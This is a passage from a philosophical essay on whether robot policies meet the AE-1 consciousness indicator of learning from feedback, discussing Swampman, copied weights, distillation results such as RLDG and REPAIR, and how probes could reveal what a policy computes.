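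The second reason shows that we need an account of action, but the account need not involve the past. It might instead define an action as an output that comes from reasoning at the time. Butlin replies that such an account would have trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, the Atari player, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. A critic could respond that their present computations differ, since DQN estimates future reward and AlexNet computes probabilities of categories. But according to several theories of representation, DQN's numbers may count as estimates of reward because of how it was trained, in which case the account would still depend on training history.

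### Swampman and copied weights

Suppose a perfect replica of a living adult forms in a swamp by pure chance. Philosophers call this replica Swampman. He would walk out, ask for directions and step back from a passing truck. He has no past, so nothing he has learned explains this behavior. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, and thinks this is the right verdict. Presumably Swampman would become one gradually, as new experiences came to explain more of what he did.

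The verdict is hard to accept because Swampman steps back from the truck through the same brain processes as anyone else. Most people would want to know what those processes are before asking how they arose.

Robots raise a similar problem without any far-fetched coincidence, because a policy's weights can be copied as a file. A company can take the weights from one arm that has practised a task and load them onto a thousand arms that have never attempted it. Butlin says his claims are about particular implementations, not algorithms, so each new arm seems to need to be judged separately. Copying also does not depend on results, since it would reproduce useless weights just as accurately.

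A defender of the historical view could appeal to inheritance. A newborn's heart has the function of pumping because of selection among earlier hearts, and the copied weights likewise descend from weights that practice shaped. This extends the theory naturally, but if a robot can inherit agency, it is less obvious why a clone couldn't inherit it from the RL system whose movements it copied. The best answer is probably that a copied file preserves the structure that practice built, whereas a clone only has to match the movements.

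### The conflict with functionalism

Computational functionalism, the working hypothesis behind AE-1, seems to make a system's past irrelevant. Butlin and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm if it has a certain range of information-carrying states and is disposed to move between them in particular ways. A pocket calculator implements an algorithm for arithmetic because pressing its keys leads through a sequence of internal states to a result. These dispositions are facts about the calculator as it is now. Two robots running the same network with identical weights have the same dispositions, so under functionalism they have the same status with respect to consciousness, even if one robot's weights came from practice and the other's from copying.

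Butlin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a system's surroundings, which is why AE-1 doesn't require real effects on the world. Their embodiment indicator, AE-2, requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use that model in perception or control. They accept that a system could meet this indicator even if it learned the model from a run of coincidences and so wrongly represents itself as having a body. They don't extend this reasoning to how a system was trained, but it is hard to see why its past should be treated differently from its surroundings.

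The conflict becomes a contradiction if agency is necessary for consciousness. Swampman performs the same computations as a conscious person, so functionalism implies that he is conscious. But if agency requires a history of learning, he is not an agent, and if consciousness requires agency, he is not conscious. Butlin and colleagues avoid the contradiction because they treat agency as an indicator of consciousness, not a requirement, so they can say that Swampman is conscious before he is an agent.

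One reason an assessor should still care about training is that it is evidence about the computations a network performs. If an assessor could read the whole computation from the weights, knowing how they were trained would add nothing. Nobody can do this for a network with billions of weights, so the training record remains useful.

### Copying robots that practised

Robotics researchers often train a general-purpose policy to copy specialists that learned by RL, which they call distillation. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small RL policies on a real arm to plug in USB, Ethernet and VGA connectors. They then recorded these specialists and fine-tuned OpenVLA on the recordings. They used the ordinary log loss of behavior cloning, but the demonstrations came from trained specialists instead of humans.

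OpenVLA learned better from the specialists' episodes than from human demonstrations. It reached 100% success on the VGA connector with 45 specialist episodes but needed 300 human demonstrations to do the same. On a USB-C connector that was not in the training data, 150 specialist episodes again produced 100% success, while success with human demonstrations levelled off at 90%, even with 900 of them. In a separate insertion task, Xu and colleagues kept the situations from the human recordings but replaced the human actions with the specialist's. This closed most of the gap, so the advantage came mainly from better actions and less from the situations the specialist visited.

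OpenVLA therefore benefited from practice that it never did itself. It is almost exactly the mimic that Butlin says is not an agent, and training it this way worked better than training it by imitating people.

The distilled policies also performed differently from the specialists they were distilled from. Across four unfamiliar connectors, the distilled OpenVLA succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts and the best specialist in 49. In a task of putting an object in a bowl, the specialist had learned to finish quickly, because discounting makes an early success worth more. It let go as soon as the object cleared the rim. The distilled policy copied the early release but not its precise timing, and some objects bounced out.

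Functionalism does not imply that such a copy has the same status as its source. Butlin and colleagues point out that two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs by different algorithms, and so may differ in consciousness. Similar movements don't guarantee that the copy runs the same algorithm as its source, although identical weights would.

Some newer distillation is closer to learning from results. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, trained RL specialists to take over from π0.5 at the most delicate moments of a task. The specialists succeeded but moved jerkily, so the researchers wanted π0.5 to learn to do the whole task alone. When π0.5 simply cloned ten recordings, it also copied the jerkiness.

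In their method, REPAIR, the specialist generates eight possible chunks of movement for each delicate situation. A critic scores them, and the program converts each score into A, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. The student then imitates all eight, with weights proportional to e^(A/0.1). A chunk that scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than another gets about 7.4 (e²) times the weight. After this first stage, the student makes ten attempts itself. The specialist generates movements for the situations the student reaches but never takes control, and the critic continues to learn.

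The table shows success at joining a peg and a socket held by two arms, with 30 attempts per row.

| What the student learned from | Success |
|---|---|
| The specialist's recorded movements | 60% |
| One new suggestion per situation | 66.7% |
| Eight suggestions, weighted equally | 76.7% |
| Eight suggestions, weighted by the critic | 90% |
| The same, plus situations from its own attempts | 100% |

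With so few attempts, neighbouring rows could differ by chance, but the overall trend is clear. Performance gradually fell during the last stage when Jiang and colleagues froze the critic or weighted the suggestions equally.

On the historical view, this student is harder to classify than OpenVLA. Every movement it learned for the delicate moments came from the specialist, but how strongly it learned each one depended on an estimate of later success. The critic also kept learning in situations that came from the student's own attempts. So the student's training was partly sensitive to instrumental value, even though its loss was a form of imitation.

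### Learning with frozen weights

A system with frozen weights can still learn if it has a memory, as DeepMind's AdA does. Butlin and colleagues describe its RL training in a three-dimensional virtual world, on widely varied tasks of increasing difficulty. AdA's input covers the last few hundred steps, including its own actions and the rewards that followed. After training, it could use this record to learn an unfamiliar task about as quickly as a person.

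The robot policies with memory, such as Torne and colleagues' refrigerator opener and Pala and colleagues' MemBodied, are weaker examples. They remember what they saw and did, but unlike AdA, they receive no reward that they could store in memory, and MemBodied's memory lasts only one episode. GEN-1.5's one-shot learning is a different ability because it depends on a person's example.

Changing the weights throughout a robot's working life would make learning last longer, but new training can erase old skills. Liu and colleagues tested their method, LifeLong-RFT, on this problem by training a real arm on four tasks in turn: picking up a banana, picking up bread, pulling a drawer and hanging a decorative knot. They gave the policy 20 demonstrations of each new task and kept five of each earlier one.

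| | Supervised fine-tuning | LifeLong-RFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average success just after learning a task | 56.3% | 80.0% |
| Average loss of success on earlier tasks | 18.3 points | 6.1 points |

These results show that a robot can acquire new skills while largely keeping its old ones. But the reward in LifeLong-RFT measures agreement with demonstrations, so the arm learned nothing from its failures. In online RL, the robot does learn from the outcomes of its attempts. During an EXPO-FT practice session, those outcomes change the networks within minutes, but the session covers one task and then ends. A robot that learned from its own attempts throughout its working life would also need to keep its old skills as it acquired new ones.

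### Three readings of "learning from feedback"

The examples so far suggest three ways to read the first part of AE-1:

- **Past learning.** The system meets the indicator if learning from feedback shaped the outputs it produces now. This is Butlin's preferred account of agency.
- **Present capacity.** The system must still be able to learn from the results of what it does.
- **Evidence of a computation.** Learning from feedback matters because it tends to produce a certain kind of internal processing, and the system meets the indicator if it has that processing, however it got it.

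The 2023 report gives some support to each reading. One of its case studies is a virtual rodent, a simulated rat's body with 38 degrees of freedom controlled by a neural network. Butlin and colleagues say that its RL training is enough for agency and don't ask whether it can still learn, which fits the first reading. Functionalism fits the third reading.

Research on animals supports the second. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that a capacity for open-ended associative learning marks the evolutionary transition to consciousness. An animal with this capacity can quickly revise the value of a stimulus or an action, and can connect events separated in time. A frozen policy without memory can do neither. However, Butlin and colleagues decided against using this capacity as an indicator for AI, partly because a machine might achieve it with an architecture very unlike an animal's.

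People with dense amnesia are a possible counterexample to the second reading, because they seem to have a series of brief, disconnected experiences and yet they act. But many can still learn some skills, so they are not much like a robot whose policy is frozen.

The third reading best fits the purpose of AE-1, which is supposed to help assess consciousness, because functionalism ties consciousness to present computation. On this reading, learning from feedback is evidence of some computation, and the weakness is that someone has to specify which one. A model of how outputs affect inputs is an obvious candidate, but AE-2 already covers it, so an assessor would risk counting it twice. A better candidate is an estimate of how well things are likely to go, provided the estimate influences what the system does next.

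The table applies the three readings to five kinds of robot. Its verdicts are an original analysis and do not come from the works discussed above.

| System | Past learning | Present capacity | Evidence of a computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen clone without memory | No | No | Weak evidence, but the computation could still be there |
| Frozen RL-tuned policy | Yes | No, unless it has a suitable memory | Stronger evidence, but not proof |
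| Distilled copy of an RL policy | No for plain cloning, partly for REPAIR | No, unless it has a suitable memory | Depends on whether the computation survived the copying |
| Robot that continually trains on its own results | Yes | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Robot that adapts within an episode from memory | Yes if RL taught it to adapt, no if it only cloned | Yes, for as long as the memory lasts | Strong evidence if clearing the memory removes the benefit |

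LifeLong-RFT would not count as the fourth kind, because its training doesn't use the robot's own results. The last row also changes the assessment of a clone with memory. The clone fails the first reading because it learned to adapt by copying, but on the other two readings it could do better than a frozen RL-tuned policy with no memory.

### Choosing without a value function

Policies trained with PPO or RECAP run without the value function that helped train them. If training history decides whether a policy is a learner from feedback, this doesn't matter, because the value function has already shaped the policy. It matters little if present computation decides, since keeping the value function would not let the robot learn unless something also updated its networks or its memory.

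On the third reading, it could matter a great deal. DQN and EXPO-FT choose actions by comparing estimates of later reward, so they can't choose without those estimates. A policy that runs alone outputs a movement without giving it an explicit score.

REPAIR shows that a robot can perform well without such scores. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the student succeeded in all 30 attempts on each of six tasks without the specialists or the critic. This success rate can't show whether its network learned to compute something like the critic's estimate internally, or stored a good movement for each kind of picture and computes no estimate.

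Researchers who study animals draw a similar distinction between goal-directed and habitual behavior. A goal-directed animal learns separately what an outcome is worth and which actions lead to it, then combines the two when it chooses. In a standard test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing. The rat presses less if it is goal-directed but carries on if pressing has become a habit. A frozen arm that always regrasps slanted plugs may be more like the rat that presses out of habit. The arm could still be an agent in Butlin's sense, because his notion of a goal is meant to cover habits too, but the case that it weighs outcomes as it moves would be weaker.

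### Looking inside a policy

Butlin and colleagues warn that knowing a system's architecture, training and behavior is sometimes not enough to tell what it computes. The virtual rodent learned by RL to do four tasks, but its surroundings never changed by themselves, so it may have needed only a small repertoire of running, jumping and rearing. It is therefore unclear whether its network uses a model of the rodent's body. Butlin and colleagues suggest examining what information the network's hidden layers contain.

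For the plug arm, an engineer could show the policy the same camera images from many attempts before and after RL, and record its internal activity each time. For each version, the engineer could then train a probe, a simple program that tries to predict from this activity whether the attempt will succeed. If prediction were substantially better after RL, practice had probably made information about success easier to find in the network. Good prediction from one version alone would not prove much, because the camera image already shows whether the plug is slanted.

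The network might still not use that information. To check, the engineer could alter the network's activity while the arm holds a straight plug, so that the probe predicts failure. If the arm then puts the plug down and grips it again, something like an estimate of success is influencing its choice. The engineer would also need to show that random changes of the same size mostly don't affect the arm's behavior, since otherwise it might only be reacting to the disturbance.

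The same experiment could compare an RL-trained specialist with its distilled copy. If matching changes inside the two networks led to matching changes in movement, the copy would probably have inherited some of the specialist's way of choosing. If the copy moved correctly but did not respond to the changes as the specialist did, the two would be using different computations to do the same task. A clone of human demonstrations might also have an internal estimate of success, since people's movements depend on how well a task is going. Under the third reading, the clone and the practised arm would then be classed alike, despite their different training.

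A negative result would be harder to interpret. The network might spread its estimate over many layers in a form that a simple probe can't detect, so failing to find the computation would not show that it was missing.
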